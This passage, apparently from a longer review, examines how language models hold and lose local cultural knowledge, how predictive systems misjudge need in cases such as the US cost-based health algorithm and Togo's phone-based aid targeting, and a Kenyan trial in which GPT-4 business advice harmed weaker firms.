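| Missing data | Adding local text improves the answers, and rewording the question does not |
| Unused knowledge | Naming the place, or altering the model's internal activity, improves the answers without adding any facts |
| Suppression | The same model does better before post-training than after it |

It is hard to prove that a fact is missing from a model, because another wording of the question might elicit it even after ten have failed. One model can also have all three faults, each affecting different customs.

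### How much cultural material is in the training data

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural content in ten datasets, most of them used to train models. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items. Cultural content included facts about a culture, its social rules, its members' preferences, stereotypes, and mentions of things such as food and holidays. About 65% of the items from a large pre-training collection had some cultural content, compared with 12% in a set of requests used to teach models to follow instructions, 18% in a set used to teach them which answers people prefer, and under 1% in a set used to teach reasoning.

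Part of the drop comes from the heavy use of mathematics, code and science in the later stages. But the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% in pre-training to 49% in the instruction data.

The comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages but only the user's side of the later data, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival than a short request. The people who checked the labels also disagreed often about what was cultural. Low shares are not inevitable, though, since 68% of the items in the Aya Dataset, which a large multilingual community wrote, had cultural content.

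Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content. This fits the Igbo results, in which a model trained for African languages explained customs almost as badly as the others. Even a widely spoken form of a language can displace local ones. The start of a magazine article, reposted in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Pam, 2026), reports that ChatGPT writes fluent Māori in the standardised form taught in schools and used on national television.

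These counts measure only a model's opportunities to learn. Sahu and colleagues also report that adding their labels to training data improved scores on cultural tests. The labels described material already in the data, so missing data cannot fully explain the gap.

### Bringing out what a model has learned

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. If the question mentions Japan, where most pumpkins are green, it correctly answers "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* measures how common this is in seven models from 2024. The researchers wrote questions with one American and one local answer, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They compared each model's score when the language was the only clue to the country with its score when the question was in English but began with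 a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

Naming the country usually raised the score by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 points for one small model on the Bengali questions. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the difference.

Some of the questions, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", can't be answered without knowing the country. When no country was given, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities. But the user supplied only the country, so the model must already have learned which names are common there.

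The researchers then tried to produce local answers without naming the country, by changing the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. At each layer of processing, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists over questions that named the country, did the same for questions that did not, and subtracted:

*v* = average *h* with the country − average *h* without it

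The result, called a steering vector (*v*), is roughly the difference that naming the country makes inside the model. The researchers added α*v* to *h* while the model answered questions that didn't name a country, where α sets the strength of the steering. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| | No country named | Steered with other countries' vectors | Steered with the country's own vector | Country named |
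|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 91% |

Steering recovered part of the benefit of naming the country. Even an average of the other countries' vectors helped, which suggests the model has something like a general setting for answering locally. With only two options, that setting might just push the model away from the American answer, but the researchers found a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures.

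A vector computed only from questions about personal names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. Names contain no information about cities, so this is good evidence that the model already contained the knowledge but was not using it. On a harder test of cultural facts, the same vector raised the score only from 75% to 77%.

Naming a country also made the models' short stories more alike and, according to an automated judge, more stereotyped. Steered stories stayed nearly as varied as those written without a country. The judge rated them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture, but nobody from the cultures concerned read them.

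The experiment is strong evidence that models have unused knowledge of well-documented national facts. It also showed that language is a weak cue, which helps explain why translating questions improved the estimates for 90 societies only modestly. But a steering vector can only bring out what the model learned in training. If the training data included no text about the farmer's canal, naming her village may just produce a more stereotyped answer about villages.

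### What post-training removes

The best way to test for suppression is to follow one model through its training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the untuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, with versions from three successive stages of a post-training programme called Tulu 3. Each version predicted how particular people in 12 countries had answered six questions from the World Values Survey, based on a profile of each person. The profiles were about 60 words long and included details such as age, religion and trust in others. There were 10,000 predictions in all.

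For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of people's real answers:

σᵣ = σ(predicted) ÷ σ(real)

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. Suppose four households want turns of 2, 2, 8 and 8 hours, and a model predicts 4, 4, 7 and 7. The standard deviations are 3 and 1.5, so σᵣ is 0.5, meaning the predictions are half as spread out as the households' answers. A model that predicted 8, 8, 2 and 2 would score a perfect 1, because σᵣ does not depend on which household gave which answer.

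In the table, the Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Spread kept, all countries | Spread kept, Western | Spread kept, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
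| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preferred-answers version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

As the suppression explanation predicts, the first stage of post-training halved the spread, barely improved accuracy, and opened a gap between Western and other countries.

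The untuned model's predictions were less accurate on average, however, and varied more than people's answers did, so some of that variety was noise. Its distribution of answers was still closer to the real one than that of any other model in the study, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026. Ziaei had to word the prompt differently for the untuned model because it cannot hold a conversation, and this change may account for some of the drop. Ziaei also followed only one family of models through every stage.

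The last row of the table shows the effect of training on local data. Ziaei trained the model on 100,000 answers that people in the same 12 countries had given to 15 other questions. This raised accuracy by 8.2 points but reduced the spread further. In Nigeria, the model got 60.9% of answers right while keeping only 11% of the spread. A model can gain accuracy by predicting the most typical answer more often. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%.

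A program that gives one estimate per profile inevitably loses some of the spread in answers, because people with the same profile answer differently. Ziaei estimated that an ideal program of this kind would keep about 31% of the spread, both on average and in Nigeria. The survey-trained model kept much less than that in Nigeria and Ethiopia, so it missed differences that could have been predicted even from the short profiles.

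The survey-trained model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would answer "never" when asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife. On the survey's scale from 1 (never) to 10, Kenyans averaged 3.44. Developers have good reason to train an assistant not to condone violence, but a women's group planning a campaign in Kenya would need to know what people actually think.

Making the model choose its words more randomly changed almost nothing. Rewarding a smaller model for giving answers that were common among people made the spread of answers much worse, because the most common answer earned the largest reward. Ziaei had more success with GPT-4o, which had also predicted "never" for everybody, by asking it to estimate how many people would give each answer and then drawing answers from that estimate. On the question about wife-beating, the spread rose from zero to 1.02. GPT-4o had therefore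 learned that people disagreed, although its answers to the usual prompt didn't show this. But the method exaggerated disagreement on other questions, such as how important family is, and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

### What to ask members for

Survey answers may be the wrong kind of local data. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset covering more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values. They then picked realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each one, and wrote what they thought was the right response. They did this once for their own views and once for what they believed their community expected.

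People's questionnaire answers predicted little about their judgements in particular situations. When someone ranked one value above another in a situation, their answers predicted the order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had translated the participants' rankings into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the figure. But participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They ranked conformity above independence on law and justice, but well below it on choices about their own lives.

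It also matters which people within a culture are sampled. On the researchers' scale, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A developer who consulted only young people in Seoul might therefore misjudge older Koreans nearly as badly as if they had consulted people in another country.

Hiring local people to rate a chatbot's answers may not teach it local values either. Yao and colleagues examined existing conversations on values and controversial subjects, in which users explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Post-training on such ratings would mostly teach a model to be helpful in general.

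Yao and colleagues also suggest treating community data as a prior, or starting assumption, that should not override the values a user expresses. They did not test this proposal. If most people in a village refuse the first offer of food, a chatbot could begin by assuming that a villager will too, and drop the assumption when she says she finds the custom silly.

This works well for her own conduct but less well for the canal, because a farmer who tells a chatbot that mourners should lose their turns has not changed what her neighbours will accept. The chatbot would have to keep her values separate from its estimate of what the community expects, as the dataset does. Yao and colleagues found that when language models simulated members of these cultures, the results were usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. Users' corrections may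 therefore be most useful on personal matters.

### Recording what customs mean

Questionnaires and rankings leave out most of what a thick description would include. Large organisations have relied on figures such as income or test scores because nobody could read millions of accounts of people's lives. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to help produce and analyse thick descriptions in large numbers.

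Their most concrete suggestion is to automate part of what social scientists call qualitative coding. A researcher writes a detailed definition of something to look for, such as signs of anger in a message, and research assistants score each text from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). A model could draft a new definition for each subject and apply it, while people check a sample. For the canal, it might go through hundreds of recorded conversations about missed turns and mark where people appealed to need, fairness or an old favour.

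Scoring turns the descriptions back into numbers, which creates a tension in the proposal. Kommers and colleagues accept that their method could impose one standard less visibly. They want systems to preserve conflicting interpretations and to combine members' experience with the distance of a trained observer. They also warn that a state able to analyse what people's actions mean could use this ability to watch them.

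The paper reports no experiment, and evidence from other work is mixed. GPT-4o inferred useful unstated steps from conversations between tutors and pupils, which suggests that a model can analyse a detailed record. But when models had to explain Igbo customs without such a record, they mostly invented the reasons. The proposal is therefore much safer if the model sorts what villagers have said than if it writes the interpretation itself.

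### A community that keeps its own recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can keep control over who collects and uses its records. According to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, it dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its archive holds more than 30 years of recordings, including about 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku Media builds its models only from material given with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership of it.

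Te Hiku used this material to build a speech recognition system. Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), another repost of the magazine article, reports that the system is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes it with English. Te Hiku licenses its tools under terms named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which forbid using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships and requires every product to benefit Māori people.

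Local control can also improve the data. RNZ published the terms of one project, which included a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names that people no longer use. An outside developer might not notice errors with these or treat them as important.

Te Hiku's results concern speech recognition, which is very different from advising people about customs. Not every village can repeat them, since few have decades of recordings, and Te Hiku also won seven years of government research funding. Its example does show that a community can get working language technology without handing its records to a large company.

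### Who may state what a tradition requires

A community that controls its data has someone to hold responsible for what a model learns, but its members may still disagree. The Spinoff quotes a Māori speaker named Shedlock, who thinks knowledge changes meaning when nobody in the community has vouched for its truth. He adds that many people hold such knowledge at any one time. If two of them vouch for different versions, a developer has to choose one, include both or leave the matter out.

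More data can settle some disagreements. If the canal households disagree about whether their grandparents passed on a mourner's turn in a particular drought, they might find the answer in an old recording. A survey could also correct a false belief about what the neighbours think.

Other disagreements would remain even if the records were complete. Suppose seven of the ten households think a mourner's turn should pass to the next field, and three think the family should keep it. The seven households have 14 adults in total, and the three have 16. Passing the turn on wins if the village counts households, but keeping it wins if the village counts adults. The village could survey people on which way to count, but it would first have to decide how to count their answers.

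Some traditions leave a question to someone such as a judge, a priest or the oldest member of a family rather than to a majority, so a perfect forecast of majority opinion could still be wrong about what the tradition requires. Records can show whom people have usually obeyed, but not that they ought to go on obeying that person, especially if those who lost by the decisions, such as widows or tenants, never had a say in who made them.

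Communities usually end such arguments by accepting a procedure, and a model can learn which one. A chatbot could tell the farmer that the canal committee decides about missed turns. It could also explain why three households object to the committee's current rule, without presenting the majority's rule as the tradition.

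## Estimating need from records of past behaviour

Public offices that want to help the households in greatest need have to identify them among thousands they have never visited, and many use predictive systems to do so. These systems usually learn from records such as clinic visits, benefit claims and phone calls. Such records are good evidence of habits but weaker evidence of need, meaning what people must have to avoid serious harm, because they show only what people asked for, could afford or received.

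### Two villages and one clinic

Suppose two villages have five residents each, and each resident has between zero and four chronic illnesses. The clinic is in the near village, where people make two visits a year for each illness. People in the far village have to walk three hours to reach it, and they make one visit a year for each illness.

| Chronic illnesses | Visits a year, near village | Visits a year, far village |
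|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **Total: 10 in each village** | **20** | **10** |

A system trained to predict visits would rank the far village as healthier, although the two villages are equally ill. A nurse who had time to look after four people and chose those with the most predicted visits would take three from the near village and one from the far village. She would choose a near villager with two illnesses over a far villager with three.

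Testing the system on new records would not expose the mistake, because next year's visits would follow the same pattern and the system would predict them accurately. Leaving the village's name out of the data would not help either, since each person's past visits already reflect the distance. The mistake could even grow if the nurse encouraged her patients to see the doctor more often, because the next version of the system would then rate the near village's need even higher.

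Heavy use of services can also affect predictions in less obvious ways. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

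### An audit of scores that predicted cost

The best-known audit of this problem is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained the scores that one large academic hospital had used for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' costs and medical records, which outside auditors rarely get.

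The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

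Both findings can be true because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. The health system also spent less on specialist care for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, so some of them may have received treatment late.

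To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no one could have fully predicted.

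The researchers then trained new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. The program that predicted illness was worse at identifying costly patients, since those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the program that predicted cost.

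Review by doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme of extra help, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced almost the same share, 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors did not control every decision, because eligibility rules also affected who joined.

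The audit's own measure of need, a count of diagnosed illnesses, was also a proxy, because it left out any illness that no doctor had examined. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the audit may have understated how much sicker they were.

Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the program predicted reduced the bias by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for choosing a less biased prediction target, which its developers tested on data from the same case. They used it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and report that it could identify the least biased one using a sample of 1,024 patients. This could make it much easier to check a target before building a system, but the method can only compare recorded outcomes.

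The audit does not show how systems in use today perform, but algorithms are still common in the industry. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an organisation that pays for health care as saying it used them in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

### Finding poor people through phone records in Togo

Records of behaviour can be useful if a system learns how they relate to a more direct measure of need. Togo's government tried this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, a programme that sent people about $10 every two weeks by mobile phone. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not cover poverty, so it used voter registrations instead. It began with people around the capital who were registered under an informal occupation, because the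 lockdown had stopped many of them from working.

The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed a method for this, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed phone subscribers and trained a program to estimate people's poverty from their phone use. The program estimated the poverty of subscribers who had not been surveyed, and the government paid those the program ranked as poorest.

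The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They used a phone survey of 8,915 people in the rural areas. They also used an earlier household survey to simulate a nationwide programme.

| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, simulated national programme |
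|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Poverty score from ten questions | No data | 40% |
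| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone records missed fewer poor people than any other method the researchers could test. Their advantage was smaller nationally, where choosing agricultural workers, the poorest occupational group, did slightly better. The two most accurate methods in the national simulation need up-to-date information about every household, which Togo did not have. One of them, the proxy means test, estimates a household's consumption from its possessions and other characteristics. Aiken and colleagues think the 37% reported for it is probably too optimistic, because such formulas become less accurate as they age.

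The phone program's advantage also depended on recent data. When either the program or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

The important difference between the Togolese system and the American programme was what each was trained to predict. The Togolese system used phone records to estimate poverty as measured by a survey. If the researchers had trained it to predict who had received aid before, it might have learned to favour people who already knew how to get help. The target in the rural programme was still imperfect, because the phone survey could not measure consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test that accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption.

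People without phones were missing from the records. Aiken and colleagues found that the program was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they compared only households with phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Roughly 40% of the eligible population tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, and registration took an average of four attempts. A more accurate program would not have removed any of these obstacles. They overlap, so multiplying the percentages would not give the share of poor people who were paid.

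The comparison did not include asking villagers which of their neighbours were poorest. Many aid programmes use this method, and Aiken and colleagues say their results do not justify replacing it. Neighbours may know about a failed harvest or a son who has stopped sending money home, but they may also favour their relatives. The study therefore does not show whether phone records identify the poorest people better than a community's own knowledge does.

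### Why individual lives are hard to predict

Even directly measured life outcomes can be hard to predict several years ahead. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, such as a child's grades at 15 and whether the family had been evicted. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's. Prediction errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

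A plain accuracy figure could have hidden this failure. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. A program that predicted no evictions would have been right about 94% of those families but would have found none that needed help. The best score for predicting children's grades was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everybody and 1 means perfect prediction.

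In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to find out why the children's grades were hard to predict. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than predicted. They did not tell the main interviewer a child's grades or the prediction, to avoid steering the conversation towards a neat explanation.

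They divide a program's average squared error into two parts. *X* stands for everything recorded about a person, *Y* for the outcome, *f*(*X*) for the program's prediction, and E for an average over people:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The average squared error of a program's predictions has two parts. Irreducible error arises because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Learning error arises when the program misjudges the average outcome for people with those records. Suppose two children have identical records, and one gets a grade average of 2 and the other a 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which is off by 1 each time, so the irreducible error is 1. If the program predicts 3.5 for both, it adds a learning error of 0.25 (0.5 squared), for a total of 1.25.

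The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events that happened after the data collection ended. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed. A boy who attended school online did badly in the one term when he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs.

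Other facts were available at the time, but the survey did not ask about them. A girl called Lola in the study had a grade average of 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. Such help matters a great deal when estimating need in a village, because a household that looks desperate in the records may be fed by its neighbours, while a slightly richer one that has quarrelled with everybody may get no help.

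The survey also measured some things too crudely. A girl who said she was "not very close" to her mother chose the lowest available answer. In the interview she described physical fights and being put out of the house, but the program could not distinguish her from others who gave the same answer.

Collecting more data does not necessarily solve the problem. Data on more people reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but they also make it harder to learn what each combination of facts means. The Challenge gave teams 12,942 facts about each family, but the grades of only 2,121 children to learn from. By contrast, the registers in the Dutch contest on births covered millions of people but left out their plans.

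Lundberg and colleagues expect similar limits in other long-range predictions based on surveys, but call this speculation because they studied only one outcome. An interview also cannot prove that a particular event changed a child's grades. Still, they point out that researchers can often estimate a group's average well even when they cannot predict outcomes for its members. So an office might have good evidence that the far village needs a nurse without knowing which households will need her most.

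### Better predictions or more help

If individual predictions will remain poor, an office may do better to spend its money on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options. They consider an office that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can afford to examine a share α. It examines the people with the worst predictions, and its success is the proportion of the worst-off whom it reaches:

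*V* = Pr(examined | among the worst-off)

The prediction-access ratio compares the two ways of raising *V*:

PAR = gain in *V* from examining more people ÷ gain in *V* from better predictions

Suppose an office wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can examine 20% of it. Its predictions explain 25% of the variation in how well off people are (an *R*² of 0.25). If outcomes and errors are normally distributed, the office will find about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising *R*² to 0.45 would increase this to about 54%, while examining 40% of the population instead would increase it to about 69%. Examining another 20% of the population therefore improves the result more than twice as much as adding 0.20 to *R*².

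Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when an office can barely predict need at all, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it can examine exactly as many people as it needs to find. Between these extremes, being able to examine more people usually helps more than predicting slightly better, especially when the office can examine only a small part of the group in need.

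In a study of records of 274,515 German jobseekers, a predictive program explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. Examining the 10% of cases with the longest predicted unemployment would have found 28% of these long periods, and examining 25% would have found 56%. To find three quarters, an office would have had to examine about 40% of cases. A much simpler program, with rules that fit on one sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk. An office could make up that difference by examining some more people, and its staff could explain the rules to anyone they turned down.

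The PAR alone does not show which option is better value, because a percentage point of capacity and a hundredth of *R*² may cost very different amounts. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend expanding capacity only if its cost, divided by the cost of better predictions, is below the PAR. If examining more people costs three times as much as improving predictions but achieves only twice as much, the office should improve its predictions. The analysis assumes that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice, but less so for an inspection that a family might find humiliating.

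More capacity can also make up for a poor choice of target, but better predictions of the same target cannot. In the example of the two villages, the system already predicts visits perfectly. If the nurse could look after five people, she would also see the person with three illnesses in the far village, and so reach everyone with three or more. But a person who was too ill to walk to the clinic and had no recorded visits would still be at the bottom of the list.

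### Needs, wants and lowered expectations

Both parts of Lundberg and colleagues' equation measure how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome. If that outcome is not what the office cares about, a program could reduce both parts to zero and still help the wrong people. The usual checks may not reveal this mismatch. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that health costs would have passed a conventional validity test because they are reliable and well recorded, even though they are a poor substitute for need when people have unequal access to care.

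Asking people what they need may not solve this problem, because they may instead describe what they want or what they have learned to expect. A woman in the far village who has twice walked three hours to find the clinic closed may sincerely say that she can manage without one.

The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences like this woman's "adaptive" and compared them to that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people deprived for a long time may come to want only what seems possible, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. If people have lowered their expectations in this way, a system trained on their requests or satisfaction ratings would underestimate their needs.

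This argument can be misused, because an office could dismiss any answer it disliked as the product of deprivation. Some people in the far village may prefer a local healer for reasons unrelated to the walk. To find out, the office could send a nurse there for six months and then ask again. If the woman who had said she could manage now wanted the clinic, she had probably given her earlier answer because the clinic was out of reach. If she still preferred the healer, the office would have much less reason to discount her view. Her second answer would also reflect her circumstances, but she would have tried both options.

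People who agree about the facts can also disagree about which need should come first. In the comparison of methods in Togo, choosing informal workers was worse at reaching poor people than choosing at random, but the government had originally wanted to help people who had lost their work. Aiken and colleagues suggest that after a disaster, a program could look for people whose consumption has fallen the most instead of those who consume the least. A trader who has lost most of her income might then come before a farmer who has always been poorer than the trader is now. Phone records might help to estimate both loss and poverty, but someone would still have to decide which the aid was for.

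## What happens when people follow a model's advice

Researchers can check a prediction against records, but they learn whether advice was good only after people have acted on it. The clearest test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the advice. The two groups should then be alike in other ways, so a later difference between them probably comes from the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya.

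### A trial with 640 businesses

In 2023 the owners answered an online advertisement that did not mention AI. Most of them sold food or clothes, farmed, or offered computer services. Otis and colleagues surveyed their revenue and profit three times, then gave 322 of them an AI assistant on WhatsApp and the other 318 links to International Labour Organization training guides. The guides served as a placebo, because earlier research had found that just sending people such material does not improve their businesses. The researchers then surveyed everyone four more times, finishing that November.

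The assistant was the 2023 model GPT-4 with about a page of instructions. It was supposed to act as a business mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, find out where the business was and what it sold, and offer three to five strategies that were easy to carry out. The researchers spent several months on these instructions and asked Kenyan entrepreneurs to comment on the answers, but did not train the model further. Any information the assistant had about a particular street or market therefore had to come from GPT-4's original training or from the owner. The researchers encouraged owners to describe their situation in detail and warned them that some advice might be wrong.

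The table shows the effect on an index combining the weekly and monthly revenue and profit that owners reported. "Weaker" businesses were those below the median before the trial. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result, and these values include a correction for testing several effects at once.

| | Effect of access to the assistant | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | No clear effect | 0.32 |
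| Weaker businesses | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Stronger businesses | Over 15% better | 0.09 |
| Gap between weaker and stronger | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 |

An earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues had estimated the loss for weaker businesses at about 8%. The gain among stronger businesses is less well supported than that loss and could more easily be due to chance. There was no clear average effect, so anyone who looked only at the average might have missed the difference between the two groups and concluded that the assistant was harmless.

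The owners were 26 years old on average, and nine in ten had at least started college, so the results may not apply to older or less educated people. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A better model might give fewer bad suggestions, but the owner would still have to describe the business and decide what to do.

### Choosing from the same list

One owner in the trial sold milk. When his supplier raised the price, he raised his own and lost customers, so he asked the assistant how to make people understand. It gave him five ideas, and he asked for more about the last one, flexible pricing. Its suggestions included an extra litre for anyone who bought ten and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. Both would have reduced his margin just after his costs had gone up.

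He then asked what else he could sell and chose other dairy products from another list of five. The assistant told him to ask his customers what they wanted, find a good supplier and start with a small quantity. He reported that he had found no reliable supplier, that customers did not like the new products, and that he could not find out why. Later he wrote that he had tried yoghurt without success. The assistant suggested cheese, desserts and more market research. It had no information about what people near his shop liked to eat, so it could only keep telling him to find out.

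The owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus instead questioned the assistant's advice. When it recommended unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and sponsoring local events, the owner replied that the dishes would cost more to make, that customers on low and middle incomes might not pay for them, and that sponsorship could be expensive. The assistant then suggested cheaper ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards. After discussing the ideas with the staff, the owner tried one new special meal, which brought in fairly good returns. When the assistant advised asking customers for feedback, the owner objected that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not apply on other days. The assistant then suggested asking the regulars and watching which dishes came back with leftovers.

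The assistant's first answers were equally general in both conversations. The stall owner made the advice usable by supplying local facts and rejecting what did not fit. But Otis and colleagues chose these two examples and did not publish either business's profits, so better evidence has to come from the full trial.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked about similar subjects and received similar kinds of advice. Answers averaged 168 words for weaker businesses and 166 for stronger ones. The advice influenced what owners did. If a word appeared in the assistant's answers, it was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's later description of changes to the business, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's questions.

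Owners of weaker and stronger businesses made different changes. Among weaker businesses, 41% of owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on this share among stronger businesses. Instead, owners of stronger businesses with the assistant used more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific. One owner added a small salon to a cybercafé and used solar power when the electricity failed. Another bought better chicks and could sell them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150.

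Discounts and advertising cannot be the whole explanation for the losses. About 55% of the stronger businesses without the assistant mentioned them, slightly more than the weaker businesses with it. A discount may help a shop with a healthy margin but hurt one with a thin margin, or some owners may have carried it out more skillfully than others. Otis and colleagues examined the text of the conversations only after seven planned survey measures, including management practices and use of time, had shown no consistent pattern. Their explanation fits the evidence, but the trial did not test it directly.

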